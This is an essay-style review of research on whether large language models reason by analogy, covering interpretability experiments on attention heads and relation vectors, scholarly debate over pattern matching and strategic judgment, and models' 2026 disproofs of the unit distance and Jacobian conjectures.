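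Of the two business tests, only the Kickstarter forecasts rule out remembered answers, but they don't show that the models used analogies. A model could have compared each project with earlier ventures that worked for the same reasons, or it could have learned which kinds of product usually attract backers. Researchers could test this by changing one causally important detail in a summary, such as whether the product works without a subscription, and checking whether this changes the model's prediction while an irrelevant edit of similar size does not.

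## What happens inside a model when it solves an analogy

The tests described so far vary a model's input and compare its answers. They can rule out particular explanations, but two different computations may still give the same answers on every existing test. The same is true of people. People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly was some of the strongest evidence that minds manipulate symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now have similar abilities. If so, those abilities no longer show what kind of mechanism produces them.

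Anyone with a copy of a language model can directly observe and record its internal workings as it runs. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector, then passes the vectors through dozens of layers that revise them. These changing vectors are the model's *activations*. Inside each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones.

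*Probing* means training a small separate program to read some property off the activations, such as whether two stories have the same plot. If the program succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it to produce its answer. *Intervention* means changing the activations while the model is running and observing how the answer changes. If altering the activations thought to encode the plot changes the answer in the predicted way, the model was using that information.

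### Relations as directions

In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", a solver takes the step from A to B and applies it to C:

$$D = C + (B - A)$$

Suppose that each word had only two numbers, with man at (1, 1), king at (1, 5) and woman at (2, 1). "Man is to king as woman is to what?" then becomes

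$$\text{woman} + (\text{king} - \text{man}) = (2, 1) + (0, 4) = (2, 5)$$

If queen lies at (2, 5), the four words are the corners of a parallelogram. In the 2010s, programs such as word2vec and GloVe used large collections of text to learn a vector of hundreds of numbers for each word, and this arithmetic seemed to work on those vectors.

Vector arithmetic worked less well than the famous examples suggested. If queen were at (4, 6) instead, the prediction (2, 5) would be closer to king, at a distance of 1, than to queen, at about 2.2. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that the prediction from real word vectors is often closest to one of the words in the question. In those cases, researchers got the expected answer only because they had excluded the question's words.

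*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* tested whether the theory describes good answers and, separately, whether it describes what happens inside a model. People rated 4,048 completed analogies from 1 to 7. On average, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.18 points higher than people's. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", people most often answered "youth", while models produced "immaturity", which raters preferred. Most of the models' small advantage came from people's less common, weaker answers. When the researchers compared only the most frequent answers from people and from each model, no model did significantly better than people.

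The models' advantage was greater on puzzles where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, as measured with GloVe vectors. The researchers then measured the same fit in the activations of four open models. The fit in GloVe predicted people's ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the fit in Gemma 3 27B's activations and 0.03 to 0.04 for DeepSeek V3.1 and two Qwen3 models.

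The parallelogram is therefore related to which answers people like, but there is little sign that these models find their answers by completing one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because comparing whole vectors could miss a relation that occupies only a small part of the activations. The study also involved no intervention, so it can't show what the models used.

### How a property could carry over

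Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, approached the question from the other end. They took a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and simplified it until they could prove what it would learn. Their example has three training facts:

1. A pika has feathers.
2. A finch has feathers.
3. A pika is a bird.

The test is whether the network concludes that a finch is a bird. (Real pikas are furry relatives of the rabbit, but the test measures only whether the property carries over.)

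At first, the vectors for the two animals have nothing in common. Training on the first two facts requires the network to give the same answer, "feathers", for both, and this pulls their internal representations together. Let $a$ be an animal's starting vector, $V$ the part of the network that turns it into an internal representation, and $W$ the part that turns the representation into an answer. Once

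$$V a_{\text{finch}} \approx V a_{\text{pika}}, \quad\text{it follows that}\quad W V a_{\text{finch}} \approx W V a_{\text{pika}}$$

so whatever the network learns to say about pikas, it will also say about finches. Xu and colleagues prove that a network trained on all three kinds of fact together makes every such inference correctly, provided the facts about shared properties are frequent enough. In their experiments, equal frequencies were sufficient.

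The order of training also matters. A network that first learns that both animals have feathers, and only then that pikas are birds, carries the property over to the other animal. If it learns about the pika's feathers last, it can get all three facts right and still fail the test. This partly follows from the set-up, because the second phase of training adjusts only $W$, so $V$ can no longer bring the two animals together. However, Xu and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

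The same mechanism can explain some two-step deductions. Suppose a network learns that Ann works for Acme and that Acme is in Leeds. To conclude that Ann is in Leeds, it must also learn the apparently useless fact that Acme is Acme. Ann and Acme then both lead to the answer "Acme", so their representations become more similar and the network extends Acme's location to Ann.

Xu and colleagues consider their definition consistent with Gentner's theory, but having feathers is an attribute, the kind of feature that Gentner said people drop when they draw an analogy. A network that worked only this way could easily select razors over jet engines as a model for the drone company, because the razor and drone businesses both involve durable products and repeat payments. The theory that Xu and colleagues propose also concerns facts that a network learns in training. It might help to explain how a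 model produces its own precedent, but not how GPT-4 used a radiation story that it had just been given.

### Probing for story analogies

*When Models Know More Than They Say* tested models on narratives from ARN, the collection of stories matched by proverb. A probe ranked candidate stories by how well they matched a given one, using the activations of small Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters). The researchers also prompted Llama models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to score candidates directly.

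A second task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right candidates rank first.

| | Llama, probed | Llama, prompted | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.90 to 0.91 |

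The gap suggested by the title appears only for the phrases, and it may arise because the probe relied on position. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The prompted models received the candidates in random order, which removed that clue.

When prompted, the small Llama models ranked a right story above a wrong one 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. The probe did little better, so their activations didn't seem to hold much information that their answers lacked. GPT-5.2 and Claude ranked the right story higher 89% of the time, so stronger models could do the task. But outside researchers can't probe these models because their developers don't publish the weights.

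*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports a more positive result. Across the middle layers of the models it examined, a simple probe became better at separating analogous stories from others. The models also succeeded more often when the activations for individual words in the source story aligned more closely with those in the target, even though the stories shared few words.

This alignment looks much like mapping. It may have gone undetected in the Llama study because the researchers reduced each story to a single vector, which could easily omit who did what to whom. The two studies also used different models and material. An association between alignment and success doesn't prove that alignment caused the success. *The Curious Case of Analogies* also found that models often had as much trouble applying a relation as representing it. The business students had a similar problem when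 they named the radiation story but didn't use it to solve the factory problem.

### Swapping a rule while the model works

The clearest evidence of use comes from a task much simpler than a story. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random words that followed one of two patterns. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first (*dog cup dog*), and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second (*cup dog dog*). After seeing two complete examples, the model had to finish a third, such as *tree box*. It was right 95% of the time, and associations between the words could not have helped because the words were random.

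Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three steps, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. In early layers, heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and record its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, heads use those records to predict the role of the missing word.
3. In later layers, heads look up which word in the unfinished example has that role and produce it.

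To test the first step, the researchers used two sequences that end in the same word, *dog cup dog* and *cup dog dog*. The final *dog* is an A in the first and a B in the second. They ran the model on an ABA prompt but replaced the output of certain heads at that word with their output from the matching ABB prompt. If the heads recorded only the word, the swap should change nothing. If they recorded its role, the model's answer should shift from *tree* towards *box*. Swapping the output of a small set of early heads had this effect, and similar swaps identified the heads for the other two steps.

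Yang and colleagues also switched heads off. As they disabled the most influential ones, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the least influential heads in the same layers to lower it as much. The model therefore needed the influential heads. The swaps used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. In later work, the team tested 13 models, added letter-string and word analogies, and found similar mechanisms in three of four model families. The exception was GPT-2, an old family that did poorly on the task.

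The A and B records kept traces of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a problem's content affects how well a model reasons about it, as it does with people.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such mechanisms come from. They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, which let them control everything the networks saw. They then averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts ($\hat e_A$) and over many ABB prompts ($\hat e_B$), and edited the activation $z$ in a new ABA prompt:

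$$z \rightarrow z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

This is the same arithmetic as in the king and queen example, except that the network then has to use the result to produce an answer. The *flip rate* is how often it gives the answer that the opposite rule would require.

| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
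| Number of different words | 100: 5% | 500: nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Words that always had the same role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

The third row illustrates why answers alone can't settle the question. Li and Webb measured both groups of networks when they first reached 95% accuracy, but only the networks trained on ten rules had a clear, usable record of the role. The others used a shortcut based on how often words occurred. When Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply long after the networks had mastered the task.

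The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Versions without particular features of the transformer also developed records of the role, as did a simpler type of network with no attention heads. But one model's mechanism is not a reliable guide to another's, even on a task this small. In the later steps, Llama predicted a role and then looked up the word, while the small transformers gradually rotated the stored information until the right word was in position to become the answer.

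### Abstract relations may not do most of the work

A and B are plain roles. Other researchers have looked for relations with more content, such as "is the opposite of". After a model reads a few examples of a task, researchers can extract a *function vector* from its activations. If they add this vector to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt, the model tends to carry out the same task.

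Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that function vectors change when the same task moves from an open question to multiple choice. They therefore searched for attention heads whose output depended on the relation but not on the format. They found a few for verbal relations such as "opposite", and called the outputs *concept vectors*. Adding these vectors could steer the model's answers, so they had some causal effect. But a model could form the right concept vector and still give the wrong answer.

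Opiełka and colleagues found no such vectors for "previous" and "next". They connect this with models' difficulty in generalising these relations, the same ones that caused trouble in puzzles with changed alphabets.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors for the same relation had almost nothing in common when they were extracted from different formats. They worked well in the format they came from and less well in others. Concept vectors generalized better across formats and languages but affected the model's answers less. The researchers conclude that success on analogy tasks may not depend mainly on a model's most abstract representations.

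This complicates the findings about Llama, because Yang and colleagues report that the heads in their second step are largely the same ones that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82 across heads). They used a single prompt format, so the roles they found may be less general than "symbolic" suggests. The heads ignore most of what distinguishes *dog* from *cup*, but nobody has shown that they would work the same way if the pattern were presented as a multiple-choice question.

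### Who did what to whom

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (October 2026) reports that the linguist Tom McCoy compared symbolic structure in a language model to a pointillist painting, in which the pattern appears only when the viewer steps back from the dots. The study it covers is evidently *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). That study deals with keeping track of the role each thing plays, which mapping requires, but it includes no analogy task and no human participants.

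Adding up word vectors can't do this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. One remedy is to combine each word, or *filler*, with its role before adding. If $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the whole sentence becomes

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ reshape the resulting grid into a single vector. Let cats and the subject role both be (1, 0), and let dogs and the object role both be (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

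$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas simple addition gives (1, 1) for both.

McCoy and colleagues first used this equation to describe how seven language models represent lists and sentences. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a sentence from a model's activation at the full stop. The program did about as well, and sometimes better, when given the equation's output instead. This shows that the models represent the structure, but not that they use it, because a separate program trained by the researchers did the reading.

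They therefore ran a stronger test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced the model's own activations for each problem with the output of the equation and let it finish. Its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. They also edited single roles. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if it had read about polite economists. Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time in one grammar task, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

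McCoy and colleagues take the shortfall from 100% as a sign that the model is only approximately symbolic. The experimenters also had to choose the roles in advance, with a separate set for each task. That is reasonable for grammar, but most of the difficulty in the tumour problem is working out that the rays play the same role as the army.

Orderly representations don't guarantee that a model can cope with new combinations, either. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, which stores a separate vector for every word. The vector for "queen" may lie exactly where the parallelogram predicts, but if the training text had never included the word, its vector would be arbitrary, however neatly the other words were arranged. Larger models might likewise represent familiar material in an orderly way and still fail on an unfamiliar alphabet.

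### Strategic and business analogies

None of these studies used a strategic or business problem. The closest material is a pair of matched stories in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, neither of which involves a decision. One is about someone who wept over the hardships of starting a business and the other is about a village presenter, and both people grew stronger through difficulty.

Finding suitable pairs of business cases for this kind of experiment is harder than getting access to the models. Four of the eight models in the two-story study (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral 7B) have public weights. But the swaps in Llama worked because *dog cup dog* and *cup dog dog* differ only in their pattern, while two business cases with different causes usually differ in hundreds of other ways.

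Business writing may also resemble the less varied training data in Li and Webb's experiment, where each word always had the same role. Kodak nearly always appears in it as the company that missed a change in technology. A model could learn to associate the name with that lesson without representing why digital pictures broke the link between cameras and film.

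## Whether "pattern matching" explains the results

People use "pattern matching" for different processes, so "it's only pattern matching" can be true in one sense and false in another. A model that had only learned to associate Kodak with missed opportunities would be matching patterns, and few people would call that reasoning. The Llama model that completed sequences of random words was also matching patterns, but it had to determine which role the missing word should play.

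### What "pattern matching" can mean

The simplest meaning of "pattern matching" is *recall*, where the model reproduces an answer that was in its training text, or something very close to it. Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

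"Pattern matching" can also mean *following surface cues*. Mitchell's example is a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

In its most generous sense, pattern matching means *applying learned abstract patterns*. A model might learn "split a force and let it converge" from many texts about armies, rays and traffic, then apply it to a factory problem that appears in none of them.

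New problems and reworded stories can expose recall and surface cues, because both predict failures that reasoning would avoid. No single meaning covers all of the results so far:

| Meaning | A result that fits | A result that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | GPT-4 explained the HR problem in 14 of 15 runs without a hint | GPT-4 solved the new factory problem in 15 of 15 runs with a hint, but 1 of 15 without |
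| Surface cues | GPT-4 proposed underwater drones after reading about dolphins | GPT-4 lost only two points when symbols replaced the digits in matrices |
| Learned abstract patterns | Llama 3 70B completed patterns made of random words | GPT-4 did badly on simple letter strings in strange alphabets, though it could name the next letter |

An experiment that separates applying an abstract pattern from reasoning by analogy is much harder to design. In the 1983 experiments, people learned a pattern by reading two convergence stories and describing what the stories had in common. When they applied it to the tumour problem, psychologists counted that as solving a problem by analogy. Structure-mapping theory is also an account of how people match patterns of relations. Anyone who says that a model "only" applies abstract patterns therefore has to say what reasoning would add.

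Two abilities could reasonably distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. A reasoner should notice when a familiar pattern doesn't apply, as when the company in the HR problem picks its trial participants at random and makes them all finish. A reasoner should also be able to combine patterns in ways that no text has combined them. Experimenters can test both abilities, but the results come in degrees. The reasoning model o3-mini, for instance, coped with irrelevant attributes and with blurred values, but not with the two together. Such experiments can show how far a model can extend the patterns it has learned, but they may not settle whether it is reasoning or pattern matching.

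### What "human-like" can mean

"Human-like" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a model gives the same answers as people, makes the same errors, or reaches its answers by the same process.

Giving the same answers as people is weak evidence that a model reaches them by the same process. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was responding to slight changes in people's faces when he reached the right number.

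Wrong answers are better evidence of method than right ones. Two pupils who both get 14 for 52 − 38 may have used different methods, but a pupil who gets 26 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. By this standard the evidence on analogy is mixed. The types of letter string that students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too. But GPT-4 favoured whichever story came first, which people did not do, and it claimed both business stories when most students claimed neither.

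The scarcest evidence is about how models reach their answers. According to *invited talk cognitive capability evaluation*, a set of notes on a talk by Mitchell, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the original ARC puzzles, compared with 64% for people. Mitchell's group then used simpler puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The model often produced the correct grid with an "alien" rule, such as one about the numbers that stand for the colours. If o3 received the grids as text, a rule about numbers was a natural one to find. The rule it stated may also differ from the one it used, since models' accounts of their own answers are unreliable. Still, a person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of a rule about numbers.

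### A language model in 1633

Management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that language models cannot produce new knowledge. They see a model as a generalised translation machine, which rewords a statement without changing its meaning. They argue that the model presents as true whatever its training text repeats most often, because it learns which words tend to go together.

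They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything published by then. The training text would include Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks that put the earth at the centre, with calculations that predicted the planets' movements remarkably well. It might also include Copernicus, but far more texts would contradict him. If someone asked about Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun, the model's answer would describe it as delusional. Its answers would be more likely to support the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular with the educated elite. Felin and Holweg conclude that a model can't distinguish a heresy that will turn out to be right from one that won't, because it has no access to truth apart from the text.

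They argue that people can believe something before the data favour it and then create the data. The Wright brothers did this by dividing the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what experiments to run.

Most educated people of 1633 would have failed the same test, because they had read the same books and drawn the same conclusion. The thought experiment is therefore less damaging than it seems. It compares a model with one of the most original people of the time, while the business experiments compared models with students.

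It is also circular, because it presupposes its conclusion that a model sides with whichever theory more texts support. Someone could test that conclusion by inventing a small science in which 95 texts assert one theory and five give a better argument for another, training a model on all of them, and asking it which theory is right. The conclusion is harder to apply to reasoning models, because their developers also reward them for correct answers, which need not be the most common ones.

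Felin restated the case in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a March 2026 debate among seven scholars (the introduction to the same journal issue has the same title). He points out that something like the 1633 model now exists. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built language models called Ranke-4B from books and newspapers published before a cutoff year, which ranges from 1913 to 1946. Felin says that such models can't reason about new problems or the future, but he describes no test of them. If, as the name suggests, they have only about 4 billion parameters, a failure would also be weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

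Felin's argument about relevance is stronger. Ten thousand ideas form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, and nearly all of them are useless. A model can recombine more ideas than any person could hold in mind, as defenders of AI often say, but it still needs a way to pick out the few combinations worth trying. Felin says people do this with a theory of the problem, whereas a model has only a record of which ideas have appeared together before. This is the same difficulty of retrieval as in the tumour experiments, on a much larger scale. The main disagreement is over whether a model can learn a sense of what is promising, and whether that sense would differ from an expert's.

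Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli as evidence. It found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics backed more companies that resembled past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that occasionally become enormous. This is a good reason for investors to be careful with such tools, but it is weaker evidence about language models that argue through a case in writing.

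### Does a good strategist have to think like a person?

Csaszar replies that people too learn only from past experience, so learning from the past can't by itself rule out new ideas. A computer system could search enormous numbers of options, have several models criticise each other's proposals, or combine language models with other kinds of prediction. It need not copy human thought to do this, just as a dishwasher doesn't clean plates the way people do.

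People learn from the past, but they also intervene in the world and watch what happens. Felin thinks this makes the difference, so the point about past experience doesn't quite answer his objection. Csaszar has a better answer elsewhere in his essay, where he describes systems that design experiments and test strategies in simulations. A model that could test prices on real customers would no longer depend only on old text. The dishwasher comparison is about a separate question, whether a model has to work as people do to be useful. If Csaszar is right, a model could give excellent strategic advice without being human-like in its process or even its errors.

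Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School also thinks the critics hold models to the wrong standard. He grants that the criticism of models' causal reasoning is "technically correct" but says that executives rarely use pure causal logic either, relying instead on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He therefore thinks models should be compared with fallible human experts. In a study by his laboratory, experienced dentists looking for cavities had a false-negative rate of about 49% and a false-positive rate of about 31%. Lakhani also disagrees with Felin and Holweg about the history of flight, pointing out that the Wright brothers had thirty years of other people's research and failures to build on.

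The students' results support Lakhani's choice of standard. Fewer than one in ten solved the factory problem, yet nobody concludes that business students can't reason. But two solvers with the same average score can be very different to work with. Lakhani reports that consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within its abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. Mitchell calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". When a person can do one task, we can usually guess which similar tasks they can do, but we often can't do this with models. Human-like errors would therefore be useful, because colleagues would know where to look for them.

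Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes a more moderate criticism, based on experiments. In the studies she cites, models are better at recognising that one event usually precedes another than at working out what causes what. Shops stock up on umbrellas before the rainy season, for example, but their orders don't cause the rain. A strategist who confuses sequence with cause may copy what successful firms did before they succeeded, even if it didn't help them succeed.

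Hullman adds that models can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, and that they can be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information. GPT-4's success on the HR problem therefore looks odd, because the solution is to notice the people missing from the average. If GPT-4 merely recognised a textbook exercise, it might still overlook a gap in an unfamiliar report. Most of the work on causal reasoning that Hullman cites dates from 2023 to 2025, so it describes weaker models than those of late 2026. Hullman also concludes that if strategy includes deciding what a firm wants, people have to check that a plan still serves their goals. That conclusion depends less on how strong the models are.

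### Competence without performance, or the reverse

Mitchell and her critics have drawn opposite lessons from the same puzzles. The psychological distinction between competence and performance, which she uses in the Quanta interview, helps to explain how. A competent student can perform badly by freezing in an exam, and one who has only memorised a textbook solution can perform well until the problem changes slightly.

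Webb and Holyoak argue that a capacity for analogy emerged in GPT-4 from training on text, and that poor counting hid it when the puzzles used a changed alphabet. Mitchell suspected that the models could solve puzzles without being able to reason by analogy, because small changes to the puzzles lowered the models' scores much more than people's. Their experiments supported the first explanation on some problems and the second on others.

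Webb has since looked for the competence inside models, with the experiments on attention heads. Mitchell also hopes that this kind of research will settle what models can do. But even a clear answer would leave open whether models reason by analogy as people do, because a network could have a real and general mechanism for analogy that no human brain uses.

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that she had never dreamed training on human text and images could take AI this far. She calls the result an alien kind of intelligence, because it learns and reasons differently from us. She also doubts that the old test of intelligence, whether a system can transfer what it knows to a new field, still makes sense for a model "trained on everything". In a subject such as mathematics, where so much of the knowledge is written down, it is hard to say what would count as a new field.

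### Two conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematics is still the best place to test the strongest form of the claim, that models can't go beyond their training data. A proof of an open problem can't have been in the training text, and experts can check it.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shortened version of the model's proof that they checked themselves.

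The proof treats points as complex numbers. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. To get many unit distances, one needs many numbers of absolute value 1 that, when added to a point in the set, usually give another point in the set. The grid uses the numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole. The model replaced this one number system with an endless sequence of larger ones, called number fields. If $f$ measures the size of the number system, the construction gives at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ unit distances, where $B$ is larger than $A$. It follows that

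$$\text{unit distances} \;\ge\; B^f \;\ge\; n^{\log B/\log A}$$

and the exponent is above 1. In the worked example that Alon and colleagues give, it exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Since the conjecture is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit, no amount of drawing points and counting distances could have settled it.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already known. Mathematicians had used suitable towers of number fields to design codes and pack spheres, and had counted numbers of absolute value 1 within a single field. The new step was to let the fields grow without limit in this problem. According to the model's written reasoning, the best arrangements might require enormously complicated number systems, this might be an opportunity rather than a nuisance, and number fields "deserve a closer look". Noga Alon had remarked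 on the link between such problems and number theory, so the training text may have contained the hint, but it did not contain the proof.

The second result concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas, such as

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (x,\; y + x^2)$$

This map has a polynomial inverse, $(x, y) \rightarrow (x, y - x^2)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it scales areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). A map with such a determinant never flattens space around any point, and it seemed plausible that it could never send two different points to the same place either.

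In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables. He had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others published their own checks on the day of the announcement.

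### What the proofs refute

Recall can't explain either result, because there was no answer to recall. Surface cues might have led a model from points on a plane to number fields, but they could not have enabled it to complete a long proof. The unit distance result also contradicts the reasoning behind the 1633 experiment. Perhaps most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, and a model that repeated the prevailing view would have treated it as true.

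Felin and Holweg qualified their claim in two ways. They allowed that a model might produce something new through "random flukes", and they said in a footnote that they were judging AI up to 2024 and that future systems might replicate human reasoning. Because of the footnote, later results don't refute the 2024 paper, but they can still count against Felin's unqualified statement of 2026. Luck is a poor explanation for the unit distance proof. If a proof has 100 steps and the solver gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get them all right about once in 38,000 attempts. To produce such proofs in a reasonable number of attempts, a model must either make very few mistakes or find and repair the ones it makes.

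But nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts there were. Mitchell compares the situation with EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. The Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) says that even the abridged reasoning behind the unit distance proof is more than 75,000 words long. It also says that Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, attributes the result to the model pursuing approaches that people would have abandoned as a waste of time. The choice of problems may also matter. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what makes those problems different.

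The more modest claim that models recombine what people have already discovered still stands. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) accepts this without regret and argues that mathematicians can take communal pride in a new idea from a model. Guillen cites a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, who found it with Alpöge, gave considerable credit to the ideas of two earlier mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But recombination isn't much of a limit if it can overturn conjectures that experts had believed for decades. Lakhani would add that most human innovation is also recombination.

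### Why a proof says little about strategy

The proofs show that models can reach answers that mathematicians accept, which is the weakest kind of human likeness, but not that they think as mathematicians do. Parts of the unit distance argument look unlike an expert's. The model used a more complicated type of tower than it needed, for reasons that Alon and colleagues could not determine, and controlled many prime numbers where one would have been enough. A human expert might have done the same on a first attempt, so these oddities don't prove that the model reasoned in a nonhuman way.

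Nor do they show good strategic judgment, mainly because a strategy is so much harder to check. Suppose a model proposes 500 ideas, each with a 1% chance of being right. With a perfect way of checking them, the chance of finding at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

Someone who couldn't check the ideas and picked one at random would be right 1% of the time. An imperfect check helps only a little. If managers accepted 26% of the right ideas and 13% of the wrong ones, which were the students' rates for the radiation story, only about 2% of the ideas they accepted would be right. Mathematics has a nearly perfect check. But in business, the results of a decision may take years to arrive and are affected by luck, and nobody sees what the rejected options would have produced.

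*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the September results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mitchell uses the same comparison to argue for caution. She says that winning at chess did not put computers on the way to mastering other fields, and that even physics is full of open-ended questions that nobody can settle with a proof.

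Csaszar is confident in AI but agrees about the obstacle. A chess program learns from winning and losing, and strategy has no signal as clear, so he wants strategy scholars to build tests with verifiable outcomes, such as predicting how a product launch will go. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue, which Csaszar co-wrote, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the work demands the deepest reasoning. It leaves open whether models will need causal reasoning to perform well.

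The Kickstarter forecasts are the kind of test Csaszar has in mind, and the best models did well. But the researchers had already chosen the projects and the question. Mari Sako, an Oxford professor who also took part in the debate, considers framing the problem the most important part of a strategist's work, and points out that exams don't test it because they supply the problem. The two conjectures didn't test it either. Erdős had posed one eighty years earlier, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led Claude to the other.
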